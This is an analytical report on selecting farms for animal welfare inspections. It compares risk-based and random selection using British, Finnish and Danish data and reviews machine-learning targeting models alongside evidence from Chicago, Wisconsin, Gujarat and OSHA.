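US federal agencies were checking accredited laboratories less closely before anyone had made that comparison. According to Goodman and colleagues, the Department of Defense waived on-site inspections of accredited animal suppliers and research contractors. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, let laboratories submit proof of accreditation instead of internal inspection reports.

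Neither body could see how well a laboratory had done, because AAALAC keeps its findings confidential, including any deficiencies. A laboratory on probation, which can last up to two years, would still have been on the public list of accredited organisations.

Giving accredited laboratories shorter inspections can produce results that seem to justify the policy, because inspectors who see less find fewer violations. Suppose inspectors find a violation in 40% of full inspections but in only 25% of shorter ones, in which they see half the rooms. If only accredited laboratories get the shorter inspection, the share of their inspections that turn up a violation will fall from 40% to 25% without any change in how they treat their animals. An inspectorate that wants to shorten its visits should therefore keep giving full inspections to a random sample of accredited laboratories and compare the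 results with those of full inspections at unaccredited ones.

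## Does targeting find more problems than random selection?

In published results from Great Britain and Finland, inspectors found violations about twice as often on farms selected by risk as on farms selected at random. That is a modest gain for a method meant to pick out the worst few per cent of farms. Part of the gain may come from other differences between targeted and random visits rather than from the records.

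### What a fair comparison needs

Inspectors should make the random and the targeted visits in the same year, to the same kinds of farm and with the same checklist. They also shouldn't know why the inspectorate chose each farm.

Comparing random and targeted visits from different years can be misleading because the rules change. Finland, for example, brought in a new animal welfare law in 2024, so comparing random visits from 2023 with targeted visits from 2024 would partly measure the effect of the law.

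Hit rates also differ greatly between kinds of farm. Fødevarestyrelsen reports that in the Danish inspections of 2020, inspectors found something to sanction at 13 of 19 game-bird farms but at only 2 of 60 dog keepers. An inspectorate that sent its targeted visits to game birds and its random ones to dogs would report a lift of about 20, even if it knew nothing about individual keepers.

The same Danish results suggest that the number of problems found depends heavily on what inspectors check. In a campaign on medicines and sick animals, inspectors found faulty treatment records in 34% of 150 cattle herds. In ordinary inspections that year, which covered many subjects at once, they issued 29 warnings about missing treatment records across 238 cattle herds, or 12% of herds at most. Faulty and missing records aren't identical categories, and the herds may have differed too, but inspectors probably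 found more in the campaign partly because they spent longer on the subject.

Inspectors who know that a farm has a high risk score may look harder there. Suppose 20% of both targeted and randomly selected farms have a violation, and inspectors find every violation on the targeted farms but only three in four on the others. The hit rates would be 20% and 15%, an apparent lift of 1.3, even though the selection method has no predictive value.

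Both groups also have to be large enough. If the true hit rates are 5% for random visits and 7.5% for targeted ones, an inspectorate needs about 1,500 visits of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the difference from luck. If the rates are 20% and 40%, it needs about 80 of each.

### British inspections by reason for visit

The British data from 2007 to 2013 meet several of these conditions. Random and risk-based visits both went to recipients of farm subsidies, and in both cases inspectors typically checked every kind of livestock on the farm against the full list of requirements. Clark and colleagues give results for each reason for a visit. Besides the complaint visits, with their hit rate of 30%, the main ones were these:

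| Reason for visit | Inspections | Hit rate | Found unnecessary suffering | Odds of a violation, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy check, random | 4,747 | 5.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Subsidy check, chosen by risk score | 16,383 | 9.6% | 1.2% | 1.45 |
| Subsidy recipient, other targeted visit | 3,482 | 53.8% | 15.1% | 6.14 |
| Other visit with reason to suspect an offence | 15,752 | 28.2% | 5.4% | 2.12 |
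| Requested centrally by the agency's specialists | 4,360 | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.81 |
| Elective, with no reason for suspicion | 1,717 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.73 |

The risk score had a lift of 1.9, meaning that the farms it selected were 1.9 times as likely to be in violation as farms chosen at random. The agency checked only about 1% of recipients a year, so in principle every farm on its list could have been in violation, which would have given a lift of almost 20.

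After adjustment for species, number of animals, year and other factors, the odds of a violation were 45% higher at a risk-based visit than at a random one, with a plausible range of 22% to 71%. At a base rate of 5%, that is a lift of about 1.4. This is lower than the unadjusted figure partly because risk-based visits were more often to kinds of livestock with more violations, or in years with more violations. Choosing the right kind of livestock is a benefit of targeting, but making more visits in a bad year is not, so the true lift is probably between 1.4 and 1.9.

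It was so low for at least two reasons. Until 2010, the agency chose farms partly in rotation because of the score's time factor. The results also count each kind of livestock separately, so if the agency chose a farm because of its calves and inspectors looked at the sheep as well, a clean result for the sheep counted as a risk-based visit that found nothing.

The score was better at finding severe cases than violations in general. Inspectors found unnecessary suffering in 193 of 16,383 risk-based inspections and in 6 of 4,747 random ones, a lift of about nine. Because the random group had only six cases, the true lift could be anywhere from about 4 to 21, but even 4 is well above the lift for violations in general.

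Visits prompted by specific information, such as a tip from a reliable source or a slaughterhouse report that inspectors traced back to the farm, found problems far more often than visits chosen by risk score. But these visits also included follow-ups on known problems, where an inspector might record the same broken fence a second time. The published figures don't separate follow-ups from tips, so we can't calculate from them how much better a tip is than a risk score.

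Inspectors found violations less often on elective visits than on random ones. They made many of the elective visits because they were already on the farm for another purpose, such as a tuberculosis test. They may have found fewer violations because they checked fewer requirements on these visits, but the result still suggests that choosing farms for convenience is a poor substitute for targeting. Visits that the agency's specialists requested also had a slightly lower hit rate than random visits, although that difference could be due to chance.

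The British comparison has two other weaknesses. It combines seven years in which the agency changed its score twice, in 2010 and 2012, so it can't show whether either change helped. Inspection records also included the reason for the visit, and Clark and colleagues don't mention any attempt to hide it from the inspectors.

### Finland's separate results for 2024 and 2025

Finland's annual reports contain a more recent comparison. The Finnish Food Authority selects some farms at random and others with a statistical model that it fits to earlier inspection results. It then compares what inspectors find in the two groups. Mikkonen, Aro and colleagues (2025), in *Eläinten hyvinvoinnin valvonta 2024*, and Mikkonen, Aro and colleagues (2026), in *Eläinten hyvinvoinnin valvonta 2025*, report these hit rates:

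| Year and farms | Selected by risk | Selected at random | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, overall | 51% | 20% | 2.6 |
| 2024, cattle | 56% | 16% | 3.5 |
| 2025, overall | 45% | 22% | 2.0 |
| 2025, cattle | 51% | 19% | 2.7 |
| 2025, sheep | 45% | 22% | 2.0 |

The cattle results are the most useful because they compare farms of the same kind and cattle farms made up more than half of the inspections. The reports don't give the number of cattle farms in each group, but the percentages imply that about 125 were selected by risk each year, while about 55 were selected at random in 2024 and about 70 in 2025. For the two years combined, the lift for cattle was about 3, with a plausible range of 2 to 4.6.

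This is a fairly demanding test because the model selected the farms before anyone knew the results. The authority couldn't choose risk factors to fit the outcome, as happened in several of the studies of register data.

For sheep, the difference was not quite statistically significant, because inspectors visited only 37 farms. Targeting did not work for pigs in 2025, which the authority attributes to the small sample. Inspectors found violations on just 8 of 34 pig farms, and the only significant risk factor was a farm's history of earlier inspections. The authority selected poultry farms mostly at random, so the two methods cannot be compared for poultry.

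The authority took part of its risk-based sample from a second list, which it draws up for checks on subsidy conditions. Some of the factors used for that list are unrelated to animal welfare. In 2024 the welfare model had a hit rate of 55% and the subsidy list 45%, but in 2025 the order reversed, to 43% and 48%. Only 73 farms came from the subsidy list in 2025, so neither difference is good evidence that one method is better. Both had hit rates about twice that of random selection, even though the subsidy list has a broader purpose.

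In 2025, inspectors completed 79% of the inspections that the authority had ordered, including 88% of those on cattle farms but only 61% on pig farms. Targeting would look less effective than it was if inspectors tended to postpone visits to difficult farmers, which would lower the hit rate for risk-selected farms, or if they dropped randomly selected farms that they expected to be in good order, which would raise the hit rate for random farms. But they could also have missed farms for reasons that had the opposite effect.

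The inspectors probably knew, or could guess, why many farms were on their list. Past violations are a risk factor for cattle, sheep and pig farms, and an inspector in a rural region is likely to remember which farms had violations.

Even with a lift of almost 3, targeting finds few of the farms with violations. In 2025, the authority ordered inspections on about 4% of cattle farms with at least ten cattle, and inspectors visited roughly 2% of all such farms because of their risk, which gives a sensitivity of about 6%.

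Farms in the risk-based sample had about the same hit rate as places inspected after a report of suspected mistreatment. Municipal inspectors made 5,419 such visits in 2025 and found problems on 44% of them. Most of these visits concern pets and hobby animals, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The highest hit rate, 78%, came from 179 visits where an official who was there for another purpose noticed something wrong and extended the check to cover welfare. In those cases the official had in effect found the problem before the welfare inspection began.

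A regional project shows why a random group is necessary. Between 2020 and 2022, inspectors in northern Finland visited about 90 cattle farms with either no record or past problems, and found violations on 35% of them. The national figure for cattle farms in those years was around 30%, but the authority had selected most of those farms by risk too. The project also combined its two groups, so its result can't show whether either was worth targeting.

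### Did better targeting cause the rise in 2019?

For most earlier years, the published figures combine random and risk-based visits. The lift can't be calculated from a combined figure, even when the share of each type of visit is known. In *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Finnish Cattle and Pig Farms*, which covers 2010 to 2015, three-quarters of the visits were risk-based and inspectors found violations on 24.2% of cattle farms. The combined rate would be about 24% if both groups had a hit rate of 24% (a lift of 1), but also if random farms had a hit rate of 10% and risk-selected farms 29% (a lift of about 3).

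Changes over time are a little more informative. The cattle figures below come from inspection counts by the Finnish Food Authority (Ruokavirasto), and the other figures come from its annual reports.

| Year | Farms inspected | Hit rate, all farms | Cattle farms inspected | Hit rate, cattle farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 360 | 17% | 288 | 15% |
| 2018 | 347 | 18% | 209 | 11% |
| 2019 | 345 | 30% | 171 | 34% |
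| 2020 | 283 | 27% | 200 | 30% |
| 2021 | 235 | 25% | 156 | 28% |
| 2022 | 333 | 29% | 176 | 32% |
| 2023 | 306 | 26% | 172 | 30% |
| 2024 | 327 | 37% | 181 | 44% |
| 2025 | 315 | 36% | 195 | 39% |

The hit rate rose sharply in 2019, and the Finnish Food Authority attributed part of the rise to better targeting of farms at risk. A change in the species inspected could also explain the rise. Since 2017 the authority has usually emphasised one kind of animal each year. It emphasised cattle in 2017, fur animals in 2018 (according to its *Eläinten hyvinvoinnin valvonta 2018*) and sheep in 2019.

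The change in species should have lowered the hit rate. Fur farms had one of the highest rates in 2018, at 37%, but inspectors visited only 31 of them in 2019. They visited 99 sheep farms instead, and in 2018 they had found no violations on sheep farms. If each species had kept its 2018 hit rate, the 2019 mix of farms would have produced an overall rate of about 11%. The 2018 rate for sheep probably came from very few farms, but even with the 2019 rate for sheep, 20%, the overall rate would have been only 17%. The actual rate was 30%, so the change in species can't explain the rise.

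The shift in emphasis could also have raised the hit rate for cattle, because inspectors visited 38 fewer cattle farms in 2019 than in 2018 and the authority could have dropped the farms that looked safest. However, removing 38 farms without violations from the 2018 list would have raised the hit rate only from 11% to 13%.

Chance can't explain the rise from 22 violations on 209 cattle farms in 2018 to 58 on 171 in 2019. The remaining explanations are better targeting, stricter inspection and worse conditions on farms. The rise also looks larger because 2018 was an unusually good year. The rate for cattle farms was 34% in 2019, but it had already been 27% in 2011, according to the Finnish Food Authority's *Animal welfare inspections based on sampling 2011*.

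The later results partly support the authority's explanation. In 2024 and 2025, randomly selected cattle farms had hit rates of 16% and 19%, close to the 15% for all inspected cattle farms in 2017, while risk-selected farms had rates above 50%. If conditions had become much worse, or inspectors much stricter, the rate for random farms should have risen well above the 2017 level. This suggests that the authority's selection before 2019 was little better than random and has improved much since. But the evidence is indirect, because there are no separate results for 2018 and 2019.

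Fur farms provide weaker evidence. In each of the seven years before 2020, inspectors found violations on between 25% and 66% of them. The Finnish Food Authority's *Animal welfare inspections based on sampling 2020* reports that inspectors found none in 2020, when the authority chose the farms at random. But inspectors visited only seven fur farms that year and mostly avoided mink farms because of the pandemic. If the true rate were 25%, all seven farms would pass about 13% of the time.

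The overall rate jumped again in 2024, from 26% to 37%. That year the authority replaced risk points with a statistical model for selecting farms for subsidy checks, and it credits the change with part of the increase. The new welfare law also took effect that year, but new rules would raise the rate on randomly selected farms too, while better targeting would not. The 16% rate for randomly selected cattle farms suggests that the law did not make violations much more common on ordinary farms.

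Finnish officials still use the combined hit rate to judge how well farmers are complying. The authority aims for more than 85% of inspected farms to meet the requirements, although it acknowledges that this target partly conflicts with better targeting. In 2025 only 64% of inspected farms met them, compared with 78% of those selected at random. Luke's *Proportion of neglect during sample-based production animal protection inspections* (2017), a page updated annually by Finland's natural resources institute, presents the combined rate as an indicator of farm animals' wellbeing, with a warning that the rate rises when targeting improves. The indicator can therefore get worse even when nothing has changed for the animals.

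### Denmark's combined results

Denmark made both random and risk-based visits in 2020, which would allow a comparison, but the published tables combine the two. Overall, 30% of the herds and holdings received at least one sanction. The rate was 31% for cattle herds and 33% for pig herds. The authority must have recorded how it chose each herd, so it could presumably still compare the sanction rates for random and risk-based visits.

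The current scheme doesn't allow a yearly comparison, since it normally has a random part only every third year.

The best Danish evidence comes from the 2024 campaign on cattle and sheep, in which herds selected for earlier yellow or red ratings were twice as likely as the others to receive a sanction. Inspectors visited both groups under the same theme. However, the authority did not describe the other herds as a random sample. If it also chose them for a reason, the herds selected for earlier ratings would be more than twice as likely to receive a sanction as randomly selected herds.

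### Random inspections of factories in Gujarat

No inspectorate in these countries has run an experiment on how to choose farms, but researchers have run one on factories. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to allocate the extra inspections at random. Officials still chose which plants to visit in their other inspections.

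Plants that received the extra inspections complied only slightly better than the rest. The researchers thought poor targeting was the reason, because the random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials had chosen.

A mathematical model of the regulator's behaviour, with its main quantities estimated from the experiment, was used to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of random selection. In the model, officials concentrate on the plants they expect to be dirtiest. Half of all plants get less than one inspection a year, while the worst may get ten. An inspection that officials assign reduces pollution three times as much as one assigned at random.

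That factor of three depends on the model's assumptions about how plants respond to inspections, as well as on the experiment, because the researchers did not compare one group of plants targeted by officials with another selected by lottery. The finding that random inspections turned up fewer extreme polluters doesn't depend on the model.

The experiment is good evidence that officials can know things about the places they regulate that help them choose which ones to inspect better than random selection would. The British results fit this, since visits based on specific suspicion found problems much more often than visits based on a score. An inspectorate that relied entirely on a formula instead of its inspectors' judgement could lose some of that knowledge.

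Several differences make it risky to apply the size of the effect to farms. Officials in Gujarat visited many plants often enough to learn which were the worst. A farm inspectorate that visits 2% of farms a year has never seen most of them, so it knows much less about which are the worst. Inspectors can measure a factory's emissions, but they have to judge whether a lying area is adequate. The researchers measured how much plants reduced their pollution, whereas the farm results show only how often inspectors found a violation. Even with a lift of 3, a farm inspectorate could achieve little if farmers didn't correct the violations.

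The design would work on farms with few changes. An inspectorate could select some farms by risk and others at random, then merge the two lists without telling inspectors which list each farm came from. Finland already draws up both lists every year.

### How strong is the evidence from animals?

Inspector bias is unlikely to fully explain why Finnish inspections in 2025 found violations on 51% of risk-selected cattle farms but only 19% of randomly selected ones. If both groups had actually had the same rate of violations, inspectors would have had to overlook more than six in ten of the random farms with violations and none of the targeted ones. Some bias of this kind is likely, but not that much when inspectors use a detailed checklist.

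The British result is less certain. Even if targeted farms were no more likely to have violations, the adjusted lift of 1.4 would appear if inspectors missed about three in ten of the farms with violations on random visits and none on risk-based visits. A difference of that size between careful and routine inspections is plausible, particularly for loosely worded rules. Closer scrutiny could therefore explain some or even all of the lift, although explaining the result for unnecessary suffering would require a much larger bias.

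The evidence is good only for Finnish cattle. It is suggestive for sheep and almost absent for pigs, and neither country has published a usable comparison for poultry alone. The high cattle figures depend on unusually complete records, so an inspectorate with poorer records shouldn't expect targeting to find problems at three times the rate of random selection.

Only the British data include enough severe cases to test whether targeting finds them. In Finland, inspectors had to take urgent measures on no cattle farms in 2024 and on two in 2025. At that rate, even a perfect comparison of random and risk-based visits would take many years to show whether the model finds the worst cases.

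## Can machine learning choose farms better?

Researchers in Switzerland and Austria have built machine-learning models that rank farms better than chance when tested on past inspections. Neither study compared its model with an existing selection method or sent inspectors to the farms the model ranked highest, so we don't yet know whether the models would choose farms better than inspectorates already do. Finland's food authority has used a statistical model to select real visits, with a lift of about 3 for cattle in 2024 and 2025.

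### How a model learns to rank farms

In a points score, staff decide how much each record counts, whereas a machine learning program works this out from past inspections. Researchers give the program a table in which each row lists one farm's records, such as its herd size and death rate, and whether inspectors found a violation. The program looks for combinations of records that were more common on farms with violations. It can then score any farm, including one that has never been inspected, and the inspectorate sorts the farms by score.

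The Swiss and Austrian studies both relied mainly on decision trees, which sort farms by a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether more than 6% of the cows died last year and, if so, the next might be whether the farmer usually reports births late. If the answer to both was yes for 100 past farms, and 15 of them had a violation, a new farm with the same answers gets a risk of 15%.

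A single decision tree is unreliable because a few unusual farms can change its questions. The Swiss researchers therefore used a random forest of 500 trees, each built from a different random part of the data, and combined their predictions. The Austrian researchers built trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

With hundreds of records to choose from, a program will also find patterns that are due purely to chance. To guard against this, researchers build the model using only some of the farms, then test how well it ranks the others.

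### The Swiss model

*Investigating the use of machine learning algorithms to support risk-based animal welfare* (Thomann, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2024) used data from January 2014 to October 2019 on 36,904 cattle farms and 2,432 pig farms. It described each cattle farm with 297 variables and each pig farm with 179, taken from government databases on subsidies, animal movements and, for cattle, laboratory tests.

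To label a farm, the researchers calculated the share of its welfare inspections that had found a violation. They left out follow-up visits and gave less weight to older inspections and to announced ones. If the weighted share was at least half, they labelled the farm "at risk". Suppose inspectors visited a farm unannounced in 2015 and 2019, and the first visit counts half as much as the second. If they found a violation only in 2019, the weighted share would be 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%, and the farm would be labelled "at risk", but if they found one only in 2015, the share would be 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%, which is below the threshold.

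By this definition, 1,437 cattle farms (3.89%) were at risk. The label does not reflect how serious a violation was. Inspectors check 18 groups of requirements on cattle farms, including education and training, so a farmer who lacks the required training could get the same label as one who left a cow's wound untreated.

The researchers built the model from 70% of the farms, used 10% to adjust it and tested it on the remaining 20%. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. On average, the random forest had a sensitivity of 81.2% for cattle farms and a precision (the hit rate among flagged farms) of 11.5%. The AUC was 0.85.

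Logistic regression is a much older method that gives each fact about a farm a fixed weight, as a points score does. It performed almost as well, with an AUC of 0.83, a sensitivity of 79.0% and a precision of 10.8%, so the more complex method added little. An inspectorate with good registers could probably get most of the benefit from a points score with weights based on past inspections.

### What the Swiss results mean for visits

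If the random forest performed equally well on all 36,904 cattle farms, it would flag about 10,150 of them, including about 1,170 of the 1,437 at risk. The same number of farms chosen at random would include about 395 at risk, so the lift is about 3.

The inspectorate can shorten the list by raising the score at which the model flags a farm. The researchers report that a stricter setting had a precision of 25% and a sensitivity of 40%. They also tested another type of model, a support vector machine, and its results fell between those of the two settings.

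| Model | Farms to visit | Share of all cattle farms | At-risk farms found | Found by as many random visits | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, main setting | 10,150 | 28% | 1,170 | 395 | 3.0 |
| Support vector machine | 5,600 | 15% | 905 | 218 | 4.2 |
| Random forest, stricter setting | 2,300 | 6% | 575 | 90 | 6.4 |

The main setting leads to about 7,850 more visits than the stricter one and identifies about 595 more at-risk farms. Under 8% of those extra visits are to at-risk farms, compared with 25% of the first 2,300.

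Swiss inspectors have to visit every farm within four years, so the model would mainly help them reach at-risk farms sooner. At about 9,200 cattle farms a year, they could visit every farm on the longest list in 13 months. If they then visited the remaining farms in random order, an at-risk farm would wait about 11 months on average, compared with two years if the whole order were random.

An inspectorate that visits only 2% of farms a year would gain less. In a population of this size, it would make about 740 visits. Even with a hit rate of 25%, it would find only about 185 of the at-risk farms, or 13%.

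The results for pigs are less certain. Thomann and colleagues labelled 110 of the 2,432 pig farms (4.52%) as at risk, and reported a sensitivity of 79.5% and a precision of 18.0%. At those rates, the model would flag about 490 farms to find 87 of the 110, a lift of 4. But each test included only about 22 at-risk farms, and the results varied widely between runs. A few runs in which the model flagged very few farms could have raised the average precision. The average accuracy (the share of farms classified correctly) was 73.1%, which implies that the model flagged about 720 farms, with a precision of about 12% and a lift of 2.7.

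### Why the Swiss model flagged a farm

The best predictor of a farm's label was whether the farmer had joined voluntary subsidy programmes for animal-friendly housing, outdoor access or environmental protection. Data on these programmes accounted for 24% of the cattle model's decisions and 37% of the pig model's. Cattle deaths accounted for about 5% of the cattle model's decisions, and estimated transport times for about 16% of the pig model's. The share of cattle with proper names was also one of the more useful single predictors, perhaps because farmers who name their cows pay more attention to each one.

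Programme membership helps the model rank farms, but it also causes errors. The model flagged some farms outside the animal welfare programmes in run after run, although inspection results did not class them as at risk. This was particularly common among dairy farms that had also stayed out of the environmental programmes. A farmer may decline a subsidy because he dislikes the paperwork or has no suitable land, and a model that relies heavily on membership would keep flagging his farm for inspection.

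The model may also have used records from after the inspections it was meant to predict. The researchers split the data by farm, not by date, and they describe no step to exclude such records. If a farmer sold half his herd after a bad inspection, for example, the sale could have helped the model "predict" the result. An inspectorate choosing next year's visits would not have that information. A better test would be to build the model from inspections up to 2017 and use it to predict the results for 2018 and 2019.

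### The Styrian model

Obenaus and colleagues tried to rank farms in Styria by how likely inspectors were to record a violation in a given year. They used 3,122 records from 2019 to 2023, each covering one farm in one year. Inspectors had recorded a violation in about 250 of them (8.1%).

The researchers mostly paired each result with the farm's records from the year before, which is closer to the inspectorate's real task. But they had no historical data about the farmer, such as age and home address, so they used current values for all years. If a farmer handed the farm over to his daughter after a violation in 2019, the model would connect the violation with her age instead of his.

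The model was built from 2,647 records and tested on the other 475, with no farm in both groups. The AUC was 0.75, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 0.82, so about three times out of four the model ranked a farm with a violation above a farm without one.

The researchers also calculated the average precision, which depends more on the top of the list. They worked out the hit rate from the top of the ranking down to each farm with a violation, then took the mean of these rates. If the farms with violations rank first and fourth, for example, the hit rates are 1 out of 1 and 2 out of 4, so the average precision is 0.75. The Styrian model scored 0.19, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 0.31, which is roughly 2.3 times the score of about 0.08 expected from a random order.

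Even this is weak evidence about the farms that Styrian inspectors would visit. They inspect about 2% of farms a year, and the top 2% of the test records is only nine or ten records. One more or one fewer violation among those would change the hit rate by about ten percentage points.

### What influenced the Styrian ranking

Obenaus and colleagues broke down each prediction into contributions from the farm's records. The table shows the average size of some records' contributions, regardless of whether they raised or lowered the risk.

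| Record | Average contribution | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics dispensed for cattle, total | 0.131 | More antibiotics, lower risk |
| First-line antibiotics dispensed for cattle | 0.092 | More antibiotics, lower risk |
| Farmer's age | 0.074 | Mixed, higher for some young and old farmers |
| Distance from farm to farmer's home | 0.054 | Greater distance, higher risk |
| Membership of the Animal Health Service | 0.045 | Lower risk for members |
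| Number of cattle | 0.044 | More cattle, higher risk |
| Dead adult cattle sent to rendering plants | 0.041 | More deaths, higher risk |
| Restricted antibiotics dispensed for pigs | 0.009 | More antibiotics, higher risk |

The effect of antibiotics for pigs was in the opposite direction to that for cattle. It was also far smaller, partly because the model covers all farms, including those without pigs.

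The effect for cattle is hard to interpret. Few cattle farms received large amounts of antibiotics, and farms with no antibiotic data also had a lower predicted risk. Part of the explanation may be the Animal Health Service, a programme in which veterinarians regularly review the health and welfare of members' animals. Veterinarians can give certain antibiotics only to members who have taken a course on using them. Large amounts may therefore partly reflect that a farmer is trained and in regular contact with a veterinarian. If the dispensing rules changed, the model's strongest predictor could become useless even if nothing changed on the farms.

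The researchers compared their model only with simulated random selection, because they couldn't reconstruct how officials had chosen each farm. This gap matters because officials already consider risk. If the officials' method has a lift of 2.5, replacing it with a model that has a lift of 2.3 would make selection worse. The model also learned only from farms that the existing system had chosen, which can bias its ranking.

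### Chicago's restaurants after the simulation

Chicago began using a similar model in 2015. The city's health department inspects more than 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses, most of them twice a year, and uses the model to help decide which to visit first. In a simulation on inspections from September and October 2014, inspectors following the model's order would have found restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average. They would have visited 69% of these restaurants in the first half of the schedule, compared with about 50% in a random order.

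*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) examined the published data and code. The strongest predictor was which inspector had made the previous visit. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups, whose hit rates ranged from 2.4% to 40.6%. A previous visit by someone in the strictest group multiplied a restaurant's predicted odds of a critical violation by 4.7, even if that visit had found nothing wrong. The model ranked all 99 test restaurants that this group had last inspected among the first 234 of 1,637.

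Inspectors found critical violations at 43 of those 99, so the prediction was accurate in a sense. But if the same strict inspectors had returned to many of these restaurants, the model may have predicted how inspectors would judge a kitchen more than how dirty it was. A farm model can have the same fault. For example, the Swiss model included each farm's canton. The researchers think risk differs between regions, but some of the recorded difference could come from stricter inspectors.

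The simulation also assumed that a restaurant with a violation in October would have had the same one in September. Two kinds of violation linked to temperature were more common in summer, so this assumption doesn't always hold. On farms, it is reasonable for pens that are too small, but not for a cow that went lame last week.

After the model came into use, routine inspections found several kinds of critical violation more often. Inspections that followed complaints also found violations more often, which should not have happened if the model had caused the rise by catching problems early. Kannan and colleagues suggest that inspectors had become stricter or that the mix of restaurants had changed, and city staff said that changes to the inspection programme could explain the rise. The city kept no group of restaurants on the old schedule for comparison, so nobody could tell how much the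 model had contributed.

In July 2018 Chicago adopted a new food code with different categories of violation, so the model's training data no longer matched the rules. Many restaurants get two inspections a year, so the city could collect new results fairly quickly. Styria needed five years to collect about 250 records with violations, so after a major change in welfare law its inspectorate might have to rely on an outdated model for years.

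### Satellite images of Wisconsin farms

A model can find what it was trained to find and still be of limited use to an agency. In *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025) tested a model that searches satellite images for manure on fields around large livestock farms in Wisconsin. Manure spread on frozen ground can wash into rivers, and state law generally forbids large farms from spreading liquid manure in February and March.

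In those months of 2023, the researchers sent 533 detections to the state's Department of Natural Resources. Staff at the central office reviewed the images and discarded those that probably showed trees, buildings or roads. Regional specialists checked 123 of the rest by visiting the fields or contacting the farmers, and confirmed manure at 64. Only 11 of these were clear violations. Most of the others involved smaller farms that the ban did not cover, or manure that farmers said they had spread before February. Older satellite images supported the farmers' account in at least 18 of 27 cases.

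About 12% of the model's detections were confirmed as manure, about 77 times the estimated 0.16% for randomly chosen images. The model also helped staff find 11 violations in one winter, whereas complaints normally led them to one or two a year. However, only 2% of detections were violations. Staff felt this was a lot of work for few cases, and doubted whether they should adopt the model unless it could tell legal from illegal spreading.

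An environmental group that tested the same model was more enthusiastic. Its volunteers visited 383 sites and confirmed manure at 93. The group wanted to document pollution whether or not it was illegal, so finding smaller farms was useful to it. An animal welfare inspectorate that used a model to predict lameness could face the same mismatch, since a farm can have many lame cows without the farmer having broken the law.

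The screening by staff worked well. The model's less confident detections were much less likely to be manure than its more confident ones, but among the detections that staff kept, specialists confirmed both groups about as often. A welfare inspectorate could likewise have someone check a model's list before sending inspectors out, for example to remove farms that have closed or whose high death rate came from a barn fire.

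### A violation, its severity or the harm a visit would prevent

The Swiss and Styrian models both predict whether a farm has violations, because inspection databases record violations. An inspectorate that wants to reduce suffering would prefer to know how much harm a visit would prevent. Choosing farms by harm prevented can lead to quite different choices than choosing them by predicted violations, as three invented farms show.

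| Farm | Chance of a violation | Animals affected if there is one | Expected animals affected | Share of them a visit would help | Animals helped per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cattle farm | 40% | 5 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Pig farm | 20% | 150 | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Hen farm | 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 5% | 10 |

A model that predicts violations would rank the cattle farm first, and one that predicts severity, measured here by the number of animals affected, would rank the hen farm first. But a visit to the pig farm would help the most animals, because the pig farmer can solve the problem by calling a veterinarian, while the hen farmer would need a new building and might contest the order for years.

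The effect of a visit, in the last column, is by far the hardest to predict, because nobody can observe the same farm both with and without a visit. To estimate it, researchers need an agency to assign inspections at random among similar farms, and they need a measure of harm at both the farms it inspected and those it didn't.

### Injuries in American workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, had both. From 1999 to 2014, it used employers' injury reports to list the workplaces with the highest injury rates two years earlier. If a local office couldn't visit its whole list, software randomly chose which workplaces to inspect. Employers reported injuries whether or not an inspector had come.

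In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) compared workplaces that this lottery selected for inspection with those it did not. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They then used machine learning to estimate which workplaces would have the most injuries and which inspections would prevent the most.

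Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their estimates for the same number of inspections:

| How OSHA could have chosen workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (actual programme) | 1 |
| Worst injury record over the previous four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times as many |
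| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

Selecting workplaces by their four-year record alone would have achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement. A bad four-year record is more likely to reflect a lasting problem than a single bad year, which can be bad luck, as with cattle deaths in a small herd. This rule is also easy to explain to an employer who asks why an inspector has come. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), an essay by the same researchers, acknowledges that more complex models raise concerns about transparency and fairness.

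These figures are estimates, because OSHA never used the three alternative rules. They also depend on how much inspections reduce injuries, which is uncertain. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, the researchers' pre-planned analysis found a reduction of only 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, which was not quite statistically significant. That analysis covered four years instead of five. It also did not adjust for the 24% of workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later, and this omission would make the effect look smaller than it was.

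The alternative rules might also have worked less well if OSHA had been limited to data from earlier years. Johnson and colleagues tested this in an appendix by building models from the 2001 to 2006 lists and applying them to the 2007 to 2010 lists. They conclude that the benefits were similar to those of models built from all the years. In the later period, choosing workplaces by predicted injuries did at least as well as choosing them by the predicted effect of a visit, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that either was better.

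### What farm inspectorates could predict

A farm inspectorate could run a similar lottery. It would use records to identify high-risk farms, then draw lots to decide which to visit that year. Registers would show how many animals later died on the visited and unvisited farms. Slaughterhouse findings could add information about injuries and disease.

The main difficulty is the number of farms needed. The OSHA comparison included almost 7,000 cases in which a workplace was randomly selected for inspection, but the planned analysis still did not give a clear answer. Styria would need about 17 years to make that many visits. Switzerland could make them in a year by randomising the order in which it visits cattle farms, but it would have to measure the effects before inspectors reached the farms at the end of the list.

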